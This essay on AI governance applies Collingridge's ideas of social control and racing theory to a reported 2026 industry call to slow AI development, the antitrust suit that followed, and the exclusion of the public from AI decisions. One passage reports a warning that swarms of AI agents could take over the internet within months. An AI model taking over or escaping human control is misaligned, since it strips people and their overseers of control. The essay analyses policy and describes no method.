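AI safety also has its own theory of competition. In "Racing to the Precipice", a 2013 paper, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams racing to build the first powerful AI. As in Bova and colleagues' model, teams that take fewer precautions go faster. Adding teams, or making them more hostile to each other, can increase the danger. Letting teams know how capable their rivals are can also increase it, so laws that make developers publish more may have this drawback.

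Collingridge worried instead that competitors stop looking for alternatives because they are all trying to perfect the same technology. The two theories can lead to opposite policies. If every AI company agreed to work at half speed, the pressure to skip precautions would fall, but they would still all be building the same kind of model in the same kind of data centre. If a government paid new teams to try other kinds of AI, society would have more alternatives but also more teams racing.

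Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Amodei called for the industry to cooperate to slow AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day.

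Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the companies need not wait for one. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

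Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, adds that the subscribers object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself. They cite as evidence a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. A racing theorist would cite the same words to show why individual restraint will not work.

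The racing theorist has the better argument about incentives. A company that delays a release to run more tests may lose customers to a less careful one, just as a car maker that gave up high compression on its own would have lost buyers. But this shows only that the companies need a common rule, not that they must write it themselves. A legislature could do that. Amodei, by contrast, wrote that the government would not even have to take part in the talks.

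Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but asks whether the industry should police itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic leads that race and is preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreement to slow down could help the leader stay ahead. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Whatever the companies' motives, a private agreement would not address Collingridge's worry, because the same few firms would still decide which kind of AI to build.

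The lawsuit gives some people outside the industry a way to challenge the companies, but only as customers. The harm they allege is a less valuable subscription. They don't seek to represent people who have never paid for a chatbot and fear losing a job or being harmed in an AI accident. If the subscribers win, the companies may have to develop AI faster than the companies themselves or those other people want.

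### People with no say

Collingridge used "social control" to mean that people whom decision-makers usually ignore should be able to influence technology. Texts on AI governance mostly address governments and developers, and usually present the public as people to protect. Winter and Bullock want governments to have more options, and Amin and colleagues give developers a series of checks.

In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48 per cent were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 per cent were optimistic or excited. They conclude that careful policy can "assuage the concerns of those most worried". They also asked for comments on a draft. But reassuring worried people is different from letting them change a decision. Genus and Stirling note the criticism that public consultations tend to reinforce decisions already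 made when the organisers choose whom to invite.

Excluding people also makes mistakes harder to find. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* observes that Western fairness researchers focus on race and gender and are likely to overlook problems in India that involve caste, religion or some of its 22 official languages. A speaker of one of those languages could notice a problem involving that language in a day. So even someone who cares only about finding errors quickly, and not about democracy, has a reason to include more people.

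Giving people more power can conflict with keeping AI easy to correct. Ball told Wiblin that an AI company worth $50 trillion would be a serious problem for everyone else, and that open-source AI might spread power more widely. Publishing a model's weights would let a university or a small country adapt the model without asking its developer, but nobody could ever withdraw it. Collingridge wanted both wide influence and easy correction, and a society deciding whether to publish weights has to give up some of one to get more of the other.

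Collingridge's theory offers little help with that choice, or with power generally, because, as Genus and Stirling point out, he never explained how to identify the people affected or give them influence. Identifying them is especially hard with AI, since a general-purpose model may affect almost anyone. Writers on AI could not borrow a method he did not provide, but they could have kept the aim of giving affected people influence.

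Genus and Stirling raise the tension between small steps and urgent problems in the case of climate change, but it works differently for AI. Limiting climate change requires people to build a great deal of new equipment quickly, whereas the urgent proposals for AI would mostly have companies build more slowly, which is compatible with small steps. The politics, in which many groups bargain and adjust to one another, is harder to speed up. The public debate over Rotterdam harbour took a year, and Amodei warned of a danger that could arrive in six months. Todd's rule of thumb would stretch that to 18 months, which is still less time than many legislatures need to pass a major law.

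A government that skips public debate because of such a deadline is relying on a forecast from an expert with a large stake in the result. It could rely less on that forecast by making any emergency permission temporary. For instance, it could let the companies agree on a slower pace for six months, on published terms. The arrangement would then end unless legislators renewed it after hearing from critics and people outside the industry, who would still have no say at the start.
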